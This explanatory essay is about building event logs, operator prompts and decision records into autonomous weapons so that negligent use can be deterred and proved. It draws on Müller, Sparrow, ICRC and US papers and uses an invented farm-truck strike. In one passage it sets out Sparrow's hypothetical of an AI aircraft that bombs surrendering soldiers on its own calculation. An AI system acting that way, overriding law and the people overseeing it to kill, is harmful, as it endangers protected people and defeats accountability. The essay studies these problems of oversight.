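# Recording and Advising the Operators of Autonomous Weapons to Prevent Negligent Use

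## What are these features, and what counts as negligent use?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades. Automated guns such as the American Phalanx have defended ships against incoming missiles since the 1970s, and some tanks carry "active protection systems" that shoot at anti-tank projectiles faster than any crew could react. Land mines also fit the definition, because whoever or whatever passes over one sets it off. Some loitering munitions do too. These are small aircraft with a warhead that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive on it. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says militaries have mostly used such weapons against missiles,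 radars and warships, in places without civilians and with a person watching who can step in. The ICRC also says these limits are loosening as armed forces look to use the weapons against more kinds of target and in more kinds of place.

As the targets and places become more varied, more depends on the people who activate and supervise the weapon. A careless crew can use a working weapon against the wrong target. Some proposals for regulation therefore call for built-in features that record and advise the weapon's users. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, argued against a ban and recommended binding technical standards, a clear chain of command, and the collection of data on what the weapons do. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for a United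 Nations expert group, lists automatic logs among the technology's possible benefits. The hope is that people will take more care over decisions they expect to account for.

### Logs, prompts and decision records

An event log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what the system sensed, computed and did, and of what its operator entered. For example, the log of a ship's gun might show that the radar picked up an object at 14:03:07, the software classed it as a missile a second later, the gun fired at 14:03:10 and the operator pressed the stop button at 14:03:12. An investigator would learn from this that the operator tried to stop the gun two seconds after it fired. Engineers can also make the log tamper-evident, so that anyone who checks it can detect later changes.

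Müller wants the record to include the inputs that the weapon received before its mission, because the area, duration and kinds of target that the crew set before launch may be the last human choices before an autonomous weapon strikes. The United States paper adds that software could use the logs to flag unusual uses of a weapon for review before a disaster happens, much as a bank's software flags suspicious card payments.

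A prompt is a message or required step that tells or requires the operator to check, confirm or justify something. One example is an on-screen question about whether anyone has looked for civilians in the area within the last ten minutes, with the launch held until the operator answers. A procedural recommendation is advice on what the operator should do next, such as wait or seek approval. It differs from advice on what to attack, such as "Strike the vehicle at the crossroads." Software can recommend "Wait for the second drone before deciding about the vehicle" without having classified the vehicle.

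American policy already contains something close to this. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls for an interface that trained operators readily understand, for example by showing which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. A well-labelled display could meet that wording. A prompt goes further because it interrupts the operator and allows the system to log the answer or the refusal to answer.

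A decision record states who decided what, what information they used and what reason they gave. For example, it might state that the battalion commander approved an attack on the bridge at 09:41, after viewing two drone images from 09:30, because an armoured column was due to cross within the hour. An event log might hold only the word "approved" and the time. Software can fill in part of a decision record automatically, such as which images were on the screen, but the person has to supply the reason, and the stated reason may differ from the real one. Decision records can also cover people who never touch the weapon's controls.

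### The people and the systems

Four groups of people are involved in a strike. Developers design the weapon and write its software, including the target profile, which is the pattern of shape, heat, speed or radar signature that triggers an attack. Testers find out how often, and in what conditions, the system gets targets wrong. The commander has the authority to order or permit the attack, and the operator activates, supervises or directs the weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense directive assigns duties to all of them. Designers must limit the probability and consequences of failures, and testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The military departments must certify that operators are trained, and senior commanders must use the weapon consistently with its design, its testing and that training.

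In practice, the jobs are spread over more people than the four titles suggest. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three to six people behind a single small strike drone in Ukraine, even though a pilot still flies it by hand. They include the pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the decisions. Legal duties can also be split. According to the United States paper, an officer at one level may decide whether a precaution is feasible, while a unit further down carries it out. A record that covers only the operator's screen will therefore miss some of the points at which someone can be careless.

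The operator's screen may also belong to a targeting decision-support system rather than a weapon. This is software that proposes or assesses targets for a human who decides whether to strike. Counter-battery radar is an old and simple example. It calculates where incoming shells came from, and the gunners decide whether to fire back at that spot. By contrast, the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, or precisely when and where. For example, an active protection system fires at a rocket that nobody knew about when the commander switched the system on.

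This distinction does not depend on a weapon's technical sophistication. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that the American definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and that no definition has international agreement. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the American definition, which expressly includes autonomous weapons that an operator supervises.

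The border is less clear in the field. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks that may not belong to the original formation, it is unclear whether a human chose the targets.

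Logs, prompts and decision records are useful on either side of that border, because in both cases a person relies on a machine's assessment and can do so carelessly. According to the United States paper, whether it is reasonable to rely on software that informs a human decision depends on how often the software mistakes civilian objects for military ones, how much weight the operator gives its assessment against other information, and how urgent the decision is. Relying on an assessment in combat would seem reasonable if the system raises few false alarms and other intelligence supports the assessment. Striking immediately would not seem reasonable if the system raises many false alarms, nothing forces a quick decision and the surroundings contradict the assessment. A log or decision record can preserve much of this information.

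Bondar and Mande would drop part of the distinction. In the CSIS paper, written after a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the American directive, they argue that software which selects targets and directs other weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can do so without an operator. The ICRC paper leaves decision-support tools out of its analysis. Whichever definition is adopted, an operator who accepts a wrong label without checking it has made much the same mistake.

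### Negligence and its neighbours

Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same role would take, whether or not the person noticed the risk. An example with four commanders using the same weapon shows how negligence differs from related concepts. Suppose the weapon's software confuses ambulances with troop carriers in fog, and its makers have sent every unit a warning about this.

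The first commander acts with intent, sending the weapon out to hit ambulances. The second has read the warning and sees the fog but launches anyway to save an hour, which is reckless because it means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The third is negligent, launching in the same fog without having opened the warning, which any competent commander would have read. The fourth has read everything, waits for clear weather and makes every check, so it is a pure accident when a component fails in a way nobody could have foreseen and the weapon hits an ambulance.

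Müller uses the example of a collapsed bridge to distinguish negligence from accident. The driver may be responsible if their lorry exceeded the bridge's stated load. An engineer who used inferior materials may be to blame, as may an official who failed to check, as required, that the bridge met regulations. But if the river has not risen above five metres in 200 years and an eight-metre flood destroys the bridge, nobody is responsible, because building every bridge to withstand such a flood would waste resources. Engineers and regulators accept a tolerance level, which is the failure rate a regulator allows for a system used within its stated conditions. Müller expects the same "due care" from those who make and use autonomous weapons, and concludes that if soldiers can show they exercised it, any resulting deaths are accidents.

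The bridge's engineers had two centuries of river levels to go by, but failures of autonomous weapons in war are harder to predict because an enemy tries to cause them. The ICRC observes that enemies hack, deceive and jam these weapons, making them less reliable than they are in peacetime. A failure rate measured on a test range may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in battle, and a commander who knows this cannot treat every failure like the eight-metre flood.

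The U.S. Department of Defense directive calls for "appropriate care" from everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons. The United States paper is a little more specific. It measures a combatant's regard for civilians against the general practice of states and the common standards of the military profession, and it judges decisions on the information available at the time. The reasonable person is therefore a competent soldier in the same post, with the same screen and the same number of seconds to decide. Civilian deaths do not by themselves prove negligence, and a crew that skips every check is negligent even if it happens to hit a real rocket launcher.

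The label matters because intent, recklessness and negligence can carry different legal consequences. *Killer Robots* (2014), a Blavatnik School of Government policy memo by Müller and Thomas Simpson, proposed that the law of war crimes should cover "culpably negligent use" of autonomous weapons as well as intentional misuse.

### The legal duties and the ways to neglect them

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, defines much of what proper care requires. Three of its duties come up constantly.

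- Distinction: those who attack may direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions in attack: they must do everything feasible to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

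The United States and the ICRC agree that these duties apply to people, not machines, but they disagree about when an attack begins. The ICRC says it begins when a person activates the weapon, so the user has to judge at that moment whether every strike that might follow, over the whole area and period, would be lawful. Most of the care therefore has to come before launch, although the duty to call off a mistaken attack continues afterward. The United States says in its paper that activating a weapon might not by itself be an attack.

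Negligent use can therefore start long before an attack. A commander may use the weapon in conditions in which it was not tested. For example, they may take software that worked well over open desert and use it over farmland, or take a missile designed to home on a radar that the operator has selected and use it to search for targets that nobody has seen. Müller holds the soldier responsible for a resulting war crime if the soldier used the weapon in a situation outside its design or licence and the manufacturer took due care. A commander may also assign an untrained crew to operate the weapon, in which case the commander is more careless than the crew.

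Other failures happen once the weapon is in the air. The operator may accept the software's label without verifying it. This is most dangerous with ordinary-looking targets. In an ICRC example, a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily react to similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The operator may also ignore a warning, such as a message that the camera image has degraded or that the satellite navigation signal looks false. Or the crew may fail to supervise the weapon, by leaving the screen or watching too many at once, so that nobody can stop a strike that has plainly gone wrong.

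All of these failures can happen without a fault in the weapon, and most can have an innocent explanation. The law requires feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances at the time. A crew under rocket fire may therefore skip a check that it would have to make if it had an hour to spare.

### The farm truck

No such strike took place; the case is an invention.

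A crew supervises a loitering munition, which attacks any target its software selects unless the operator calls off the attack. The software labels a vehicle a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has 40 seconds to intervene. The screen displays a prompt to view the vehicle with a second sensor. The operator dismisses the prompt, and the munition strikes the vehicle, which turns out to be a farm truck.

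## Why would recording and advising operators reduce negligence?

The operator who struck the farm truck could have taken a few seconds to check it with a second sensor. Whether operators make such checks depends on how likely they think a mistake is and what they expect to happen to them afterwards. Recording and advising features can influence both, but only together with standards, training and law.

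### Where the idea comes from

Müller and Simpson wrote their 2014 memo for a United Nations meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons. Müller had been a conscientious objector in Germany and Simpson an officer in the Royal Marines, and they agreed that governments should regulate the weapons instead of banning them. The Blavatnik School of Government memo makes five recommendations:

- An international agency should set technical standards for how reliably the weapons tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones.
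- National bodies should adopt those standards, license weapons and control manufacturers.
- The law of war crimes should cover anyone who distributes or uses weapons that fall short of the standards, and anyone who uses a compliant weapon with malign intent or culpable negligence.
- Governments should permit the distribution only of weapons that expose civilians to less risk than human soldiers would in pursuing the same targets.
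- Armed forces should let the weapons kill only when they have a compelling military reason to automate, such as combat too fast for human reactions, swarms too large for human control, or unreliable communications.

Müller and Simpson divide responsibility for a weapon among engineers, military users and government in the same way that responsibility for a drug is divided in medicine. A company tests the drug, a regulator licenses it, and a doctor who prescribes it within the guidelines is not to blame for a rare side effect. The company remains liable for a defective product or a failure to warn, and the regulator is responsible for ensuring that the drug does more good than harm overall.

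The memo lists "better digital documentation of war" among the benefits of autonomous weapons because it would help to prosecute war crimes. But none of its five recommendations is for designers to build in a recorder or make the weapon advise its users.

Müller went further in the companion chapter, arguing that full digital records would help courts establish who did what and would probably make wrongful killings rarer. As evidence, he said that police officers commit far fewer crimes when they have to film themselves. He cited no study, and experiments with police cameras have since had mixed results. The chapter does not propose prompts or advice either.

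American officials came closer to the idea of advising. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the United Nations expert group that also received the 2019 paper, suggests that better software could help commanders identify buildings or areas that need extra review or higher-level approval before an attack. This is close to a procedural recommendation. The paper also cites a Pentagon rule that a weapon should break off an attack or seek further input from the operator if it cannot complete the attack within the time its commander intended. A request for input is close to a prompt. The paper does not list logs among the benefits.

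A year later, in the 2019 paper, the United States proposed recordings so that investigators could examine both how a weapon performed and how people used it. A strike on a farm truck might result from bad software, a careless crew or both, and the remedy depends on the cause. The paper also proposes software that flags unusual uses, much as banks flag unusual transactions. It gives no examples, but such software might flag a munition launched over a kind of terrain where nobody had tested it, or an operator who had dismissed 30 prompts in a row, each within a second of its appearing.

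The logging and flagging proposals take up two short paragraphs and describe what designers could do. They would not oblige a state to install a log or act on a flag. The paper argues that existing law already provides a comprehensive framework for these weapons.

### How the parts depend on one another

The proposals in these works contain most parts of the argument that recording and advising operators would reduce negligence, though none of the works makes the full argument. The farm truck example shows how the parts fit together.

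Without a log, an investigator who finds the burnt truck depends heavily on the crew's account. The crew can say that the image looked like a rocket launcher, or that no prompt appeared. A log would record the score of 0.81, the prompt, the dismissal and the 40 seconds the operator had. This makes carelessness easier to prove, and it protects a careful operator, who can show that they looked again before the munition struck.

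Before a strike, the prompt warns the operator that the identification needs checking and gives them a ready way to check it. The prompt also makes the log more useful as evidence, because an operator who dismissed an explicit warning will find it hard to claim that the risk never occurred to them. Without prompts, the log might show only that the operator watched an ordinary-looking screen and had no reason to intervene.

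Even with a log and a prompt, investigators may disagree about whether the dismissal was careless. Perhaps 0.81 is a high score for that software, or perhaps the unit's procedures allow a crew under fire to rely on one sensor. Somebody has to decide in advance how reliable an identification must be and which checks a crew must make, so that investigators have a standard to compare the operator's actions with.

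The operator also has to know the standard and the weapon's weaknesses. Someone who never learned that the software confuses farm machinery with launchers has a fair excuse for trusting the label, and the blame shifts to whoever assigned them to the weapon. An American statement to the expert group, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), notes that risk assessments can help train commanders and operators in a weapon's limits and likely effects. A signed training record would make the excuse even harder to use. The Washington think tank CNAS (2015) also says that training, like design and testing, helps keep a weapon controllable.

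Finally, the law has to penalize carelessness. Like Müller and Simpson, Human Rights Watch (2015), which campaigns against fully autonomous weapons, assumes that punishment deters both the offender and others who learn of it. If nobody acts on the logs, operators will learn that they can ignore prompts even while being recorded.

### The incentive in numbers

A simple model shows how much difference the log can make. Economists have analysed deterrence in this way since Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. All the figures here are invented and in the same arbitrary units.

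Suppose that a check costs the operator 2 units of time and effort and cuts the chance of a wrongful strike from 1% to 0.2%. If investigators can prove the operator's part in a wrongful strike, the operator suffers a sanction worth 500 units. The check therefore reduces the operator's expected sanction by

(0.01 − 0.002) × chance of proof × 500.

An operator who cares only about their own costs will make the check if this saving is greater than 2.

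| Chance of proof | Expected sanction without the check | Expected sanction with the check | Saving | Operator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Skip |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Indifferent |
| 70% | 3.5 | 0.7 | 2.8 | Check |

This operator behaves differently if a log raises the chance of proof from 10% to 70%, but not if it raises the chance to just 40%, because the saving is still only 1.6. Partial improvements in evidence may therefore have no effect on behaviour, at least among operators who resemble the one in the model.

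A prompt can achieve the same result by making the check easier. If the system brings up the second sensor's image automatically and the operator only has to look at it, the effort might fall from 2 units to 0.3. The check is then worth making even at a 10% chance of proof. Legislators could also raise the sanction, but at that chance of proof it would have to exceed 2,500 units, five times the original figure, to outweigh the original effort.

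The table assumes that operators are sanctioned for every proven wrongful strike, even if they made the check. A fairer law would spare operators who could show that they had checked. The check would then remove the whole expected sanction, and at a 70% chance of proof it would save 3.5 units instead of 2.8. Operators therefore have more reason to take care if they trust that the log can be used to clear them.

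Flagging can catch skipped checks that lead to no wrongful strike, which a log read only after disasters would miss. In this model, these make up 99 out of 100 skipped checks, so without flagging an operator can skip dozens and face no consequence. Suppose that software flags 30% of skipped checks and that each flag brings a reprimand worth 10 units. The average penalty for skipping a check is then 3 units, which is more than the effort it saves, so frequent small penalties can deter operators as well as a large penalty that is rarely imposed.

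Skipping the check can be negligent even if the operator has no incentive to make it. Under the Hand formula, which the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, it is negligent to omit a precaution if its burden is smaller than the expected harm it would prevent. If a wrongful strike does 10,000 units of harm, the check prevents 0.008 × 10,000 = 80 units of expected harm, while its burden is 2 units. Skipping it is negligent whether the chance of proof is 10% or 70%, because the formula does not include the chance of proof.

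The two calculations differ because the operator bears little of the harm. Even if proof were certain, the check would save the operator only 4 units, while it would save the people on the ground 80.

The burden of a check can include risk as well as effort. Suppose the vehicle may be a rocket launcher, and the delay from checking creates a 1% chance that it will escape and kill people, a harm also worth 10,000 units. That risk adds 100 units to the burden, for a total of 102. The check would prevent only 80 units of harm, so skipping it is reasonable. The formula can help in thinking about what care is worth taking, but Hand devised it for civil claims, and the test under IHL is whether a precaution was feasible.

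### Would people respond to the incentive?

The model assumes that operators know the odds of a wrongful strike. In practice, they may have watched the software classify hundreds of vehicles correctly and concluded that it rarely fails. If they believe wrongful strikes are half as common as they are, both with and without the check, the saving at a 70% chance of proof looks like 1.4 units and they skip the check. An operator with 40 seconds to act may not make this calculation at all, and will probably do what they practised in training.

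The model also leaves out conscience. An operator who gives the harm to strangers just 3% of its full weight counts 2.4 units of benefit from the check, and would do the check without any threat of punishment. Most soldiers presumably care at least that much about not killing a farmer. If so, operators may skip checks more because of ignorance, habit and pressure than because their negligence is unlikely to be proved. Prompts and training would then do more good than the threat of an investigation.

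Fear of the log could also lead operators to check only for show. Suppose the log records that an operator opened the second image, but not whether they studied it. Opening the image and closing it at once takes almost no effort and leaves the same entry as a real check. An operator who worries mainly about investigators may do only that, which leaves the chance of hitting a farm truck at 1%.

Proof also has to lead to punishment. If a military prosecutor acts on only half the cases the evidence supports, a 70% chance of proof becomes a 35% chance of punishment. The saving falls to 1.4 units, and the self-interested operator goes back to skipping the check. Human Rights Watch is more pessimistic, arguing that legal obstacles would probably let operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers all escape liability for what fully autonomous weapons do. Better evidence would not remove these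 legal obstacles.

States may also be reluctant to punish negligent use. According to the Blavatnik School of Government memo, a country at war can make its own soldiers safer by shifting risk onto foreign civilians, and a weapon that attacks too many things still destroys the enemy targets among them. Every country benefits if all the others use discriminating weapons, but none has much selfish reason to do so itself. Müller and Simpson would rely mainly on national courts, with the International Criminal Court stepping in where a state is unable or unwilling to prosecute. The United States, Russia and China have not joined that court, which limits its reach over some of the forces most likely to use these weapons.

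Making someone legally liable for every failure would reduce the need to prove carelessness. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, which defends autonomous weapons on grounds of fairness, Simpson and Müller (2015) suggest in a footnote that the incentive from such a rule may do much to reduce unjust deaths in war. An investigator would still have to show that the strike was wrongful and whose weapon it was, but not what the operator noticed or ignored. However, some careful people would be held liable for accidents.

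A commander can further weaken the operator's incentive to check. Suppose a commander praises crews who strike quickly, and the praise is worth 1 unit per strike. The operator now gives up 3 units in all by checking, more than the 2.8 that checking saves at a 70% chance of proof. The log would show that the operator cut corners but not that the commander encouraged it. A decision record that includes the commander's instructions could reveal that pressure, if the commander put it into words.

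It is unclear whether automation will make haste more or less common. In its 2018 paper, the United States argued that automation could relieve the pressure to act quickly. For example, robots that scout ahead of a patrol keep soldiers out of an ambush, and guns that shoot down incoming rockets give a commander time to consider a response. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow expected the tempo of battle to rise until people could no longer decide quickly enough to survive, which would give armies strong reasons to remove the human from the decision. Advice could then reach people only before launch, because there would be no operator to prompt during the engagement.

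### What if nobody was careless?

Deterrence works on people who could have acted better. Sparrow's main argument is that some wrongful killings by autonomous weapons will involve no such person. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap because no one can fairly be held responsible for the harm.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The bombing is not a targeting error. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the machine does it.

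The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets. More fundamentally, a machine that learns from experience will do things its makers could neither predict nor control, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander accepted a risk by launching the aircraft, as an artillery officer does by firing a shell that may miss. Sparrow thinks this comparison weakens as the machine makes more of its own choices, until punishing the commander means punishing someone for another agent's choice. He argues that the machine can't be punished either, because punishment requires the capacity to suffer, which no foreseeable weapon will have.

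Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he objects to a weapon whose nature makes that outcome typical.

Müller replies that the gap is already wide, since in many wartime killings nobody can establish who was responsible, and that digital records would narrow it. This is a good answer when the problem is missing evidence, as with the farm truck, but Sparrow's problem remains even when the evidence is complete. A perfect log of the bombed column might show that the engineers met every standard, the commander took every precaution, and the machine then did something none of them could have foreseen. Investigators would then have no one to charge, even with a full account of the attack.

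Sparrow had likened the weapons to child soldiers, who can choose their actions but are too young to be blamed for them. Simpson and Müller reply that responsibility in such cases is clear. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, and the lieutenants who helped him are responsible for the killings by the children he abducted and armed. Similarly, it is negligent to let a learner drive a car alone. Whoever gives a weapon to a child or a machine that is not fully competent to use it is responsible for what follows.

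On this view the careless act is the decision to deploy, and records of testing, warnings and approval matter more than the log of the final seconds. Simpson and Müller still allow that nobody may be to blame for deaths caused when a weapon fails despite being as reliable as morality requires. They find this acceptable if the weapon poses less risk to civilians than human forces would and its makers have reduced that risk as far as technology allows.

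Records can therefore close more of the responsibility gap for some weapons than for others. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that the autonomous weapons then in service were comparable to artillery. A munition that matches shapes against a fixed profile does not act for reasons of its own, and its worst mistakes can often be traced to the people who chose the profile, the place or the crew. If a system learned and revised its aims, its mistakes could less often be traced to such choices.

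The responsibility gap can also arise when a human makes the final decision. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns raw radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, a log of the display may show that the pilot acted sensibly on false information. Investigators then have to look for fault among the people who built, tested or approved the software instead, and they may not find any.

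*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper on military cyber operations, points out that a commander may authorise a system long before it attacks and later deny knowing what it did. A record of the settings and information at the time of approval would make that denial harder. But the paper also notes that a system acting at machine speed may produce no information that could put a commander on notice before the harm occurs. The record would then come too late to protect the first victims, but if someone reads it and warns the next commander, a second failure of the same kind would be much harder to excuse.

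A state can also decide in advance who will be answerable. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Australian defence policy makes a specific official, called the Accountable Officer, answerable for what each AI-enabled function does and for the results, and it requires a written record whenever that officer delegates authority. This ensures that investigators know who is answerable, and it gives the officer a strong reason to insist on testing and training. It does not resolve Sparrow's objection that an officer may be punished for something they could not control.

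Sparrow adds that the families of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. A decision record could show them who launched the weapon and why, but if the weapon selected its target after launch, no one can give them a person's reason for choosing that particular victim.

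## What must a log contain to reconstruct a strike?

A log can show whether an operator was careful only if its designers chose to record the right information. To judge the farm-truck strike, an investigator needs to know what the operator saw, how long they had to decide, and what the munition did. Designers of recorders for aircraft, cars and robots have dealt with similar problems.

### Recorders in aircraft, cars and robots

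Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958 (Winfield, van Maris et al., *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, 2022). Early ones recorded the positions of the control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls. Modern ones record more than 1,000 values, including the altitude and heading set on the autopilot. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a typical recorder keeps the last 17 to 25 hours of data and overwrites anything older. Its armoured memory can survive a crash and a fuel fire. The recorder does not film the instruments. American accident investigators have been asking for cockpit cameras for more than 20 years because control movements alone do not show what the pilots were looking at.

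Recorders in ordinary cars may keep as little as 30 seconds of data. Automated cars need a further record, because investigators have to establish whether the human or the car was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, covers cars that can steer themselves along a motorway lane. It requires a device that records when the automation switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over and when the driver overrides it. The device does not have to store camera images, so its data alone would not show why a car failed to brake.

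In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed a recorder for robots, which they called ethical because they think it would be unethical to build a robot without one. Winfield and colleagues' 2022 paper turns the idea into a draft standard, with fields for sensor readings, motor commands, the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot disturb the robot. Most of the fields are optional, including the one for decisions, so a robot could meet the draft standard by logging little more than the time. The draft also has no field for an image of the robot's display, although *Robot Accident Investigation* had listed display outputs among the things to record.

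In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested such a recorder by having volunteers act out a warehouse accident. One volunteer wore an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the arms lift heavy boxes, and its recorder saved 12 values every second. Two investigators who had not seen the accident then interviewed the witnesses and read the log.

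In the staged collapse, the exoskeleton's wearer fell while lifting a box. Every value in the log dropped to zero when he fell, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the power had failed. They were right, since the script called for the power to be cut. In an earlier scuffle, a colleague accused the wearer of using the exoskeleton's strength to push him. The log showed no arm movement, but a fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of it, so the investigators could not confidently rule out a push. They recommended an alarm to warn the wearer if the muscle sensors fail. A weapon's crew would likewise want to know before launch if part of the log is not being recorded.

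### The fields and the questions they answer

A strike log has to help investigators judge people as well as a machine, so it needs some fields that a robot's recorder doesn't need.

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Synchronised time | In what order did things happen, and how long did the operator have? |
| Software and model version | Which program assessed the target, and which test results apply to it? |
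| Sensor data | What did the weapon detect? |
| Target proposal and score | How did the software classify the object, and how strongly? |
| Screen contents | What could the operator have known? |
| Operator's input and its timing | What did the operator do, and how quickly? |
| Prompts and responses | Which warnings appeared, and did the operator dismiss them? |
| Orders in force | What could the crew attack, and who gave permission? |
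| Communications status | Could a command to abort have reached the weapon? |
| Weapon release | When did the attack begin, and when was it too late to stop? |

Timestamps can put events in the wrong order. Suppose the operator presses the abort button at 10:02:51 by the console's clock, and the munition starts its final dive at 10:02:52 by its own clock. If the console's clock is three seconds behind the munition's, the operator pressed the button two seconds after the dive began, not one second before. Winfield and colleagues' draft standard therefore records both the robot's time and the recorder's. Numbering the entries also helps expose errors. The draft's own example contains a command stamped 08:40:27 between entries stamped 08:40:38 and 08:40:40, presumably by mistake, and the entry numbers make the mistake easy to spot.

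The entry for orders should identify a person as well as a document. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for running many AI agents together, lists the approver's authority and any changes the approver made, which a basic decision record might lack.

Communications status matters most for weapons that attack unless someone stops them. If the munition's log shows no abort command, the operator may never have pressed the button, or the enemy may have jammed the signal. An investigator can tell which only by comparing the munition's log with the console's.

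The record for a targeting decision-support system should also include the options that nobody chose. *Brain API* (2026) compares two ways of recording the choices of AI agents. One record listed every option the software considered and why it rejected the ones it did not choose. The other was an ordinary approval log, with one proposal and one verdict. The fuller record contained the answers to all six questions that an auditor might ask, and the ordinary log contained the answers to two. The score means little, because the designers of the fuller record also wrote the questions and tested it on only ten decisions. But the ordinary log did not show whether an acceptable alternative existed, which also matters after a strike because the law requires feasible precautions. An investigator may want to know whether the software offered the commander a smaller bomb or a later time.

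### The farm truck, entry by entry

The log below is as fictional as the strike, and it leaves out routine entries.

| No. | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:31:10.0 | Launch. Software 4.2, target model 17. Order 212 from commander C1: rocket launchers in area B until 10:15. Operator K3 logged in. |
| 2 | 10:02:11.4 | Camera image 8841 and position saved. Link good. |
| 3 | 10:02:11.6 | Model 17 labels vehicle "rocket launcher", score 0.81. |
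| 4 | 10:02:12.0 | Screen displays label, small daylight image and 40-second countdown. No score displayed. |
| 5 | 10:02:13.0 | Prompt appears: view vehicle with infrared camera. |
| 6 | 10:02:14.1 | Operator K3 dismisses prompt. |
| 7 | 10:02:40.0 | Link check: munition acknowledges signal. |
| 8 | 10:02:52.0 | Countdown ends. No abort command sent or received. Final dive begins. |
| 9 | 10:02:58.3 | Last image arrives. Link lost. |

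The operator dismissed the prompt 1.1 seconds after it appeared, with almost 38 seconds left. The link was working 12 seconds before the dive, so an abort command would probably have reached the munition. Dismissing the prompt so quickly looks careless unless the crew had an unrecorded reason to hurry, such as incoming fire.

The log needs a record of what the operator's screen displayed. Here the screen displayed only the words "rocket launcher" and a small picture, not the score of 0.81 in entry 3. Without a record of the screen, an investigator might assume that the operator saw the score and ignored the doubt it implied, when some of the blame may belong to whoever designed the screen. A saved copy of the screen would also show whether the prompt covered the picture of the vehicle.

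Without the model version, an investigator cannot tell how reliable the model's label was at a given score. Suppose that in tests, 95% of the vehicles that model 16 scored at about 0.8 really were launchers, but only 70% of those that model 17 scored at about 0.8. Trusting the label was then much more reasonable with model 16. The investigator also cannot tell whether the crew trained on the model they were using. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out a related problem for weapons reviews, which is that after an update, the system in the field may no longer be the one that the lawyers approved.

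The log can also show that something did not happen. *Robot Accident Investigation* calls the omissions that contribute to an accident "unevents". In its fictional example, an elderly woman falls at home and her robot does not raise the alarm. The log has no entry for the fall because the robot's sensors were damaged and it had lost its connection to the other sensors in the flat. A missing entry can therefore mean that nothing happened or that the equipment missed it. In the farm-truck log, no entry shows the operator opening the infrared image. This does not prove that they never looked unless the system reliably logs every time someone opens an image.

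### How a hash chain reveals changes

A crew or an army that expects blame may want to alter the log. Engineers can make alterations detectable with a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short code. The same data always produce the same code, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same code.

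A tamper-evident log can use hashes as follows:

1. The system starts with an agreed code, h(0).
2. For each new entry, it computes h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i), where H is the hash function. The code for entry 6 depends on entry 6 and on the code for entry 5, and so on all the way back to the start.
3. At intervals, the system signs the latest code with a secret key and lodges it somewhere that the crew cannot reach, such as a distant headquarters or an outside body.
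4. An investigator later recomputes all the codes from the entries and compares the result with the lodged code.

Suppose someone changes entry 6 to "Operator K3 opens infrared image". This changes h(6), and therefore h(7), h(8) and h(9). The hash function is public, so the forger can recompute all four codes, and the altered log will look consistent. But the new h(9) will not match the one stored elsewhere. The investigator then knows that someone changed the log, though not what the original entry was.

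Each code protects only what the system recorded before lodging it. If the system lodges a code once a minute, at 10:02:00 and 10:03:00, malicious software on the console could rewrite everything from the target label to the dive before the system lodges the second code. Lodging a code immediately after important events, such as a dismissed prompt, would make this much harder. The checksums in Winfield and colleagues' draft standard for robots reveal accidental damage to a record, but anyone who alters a record on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match.

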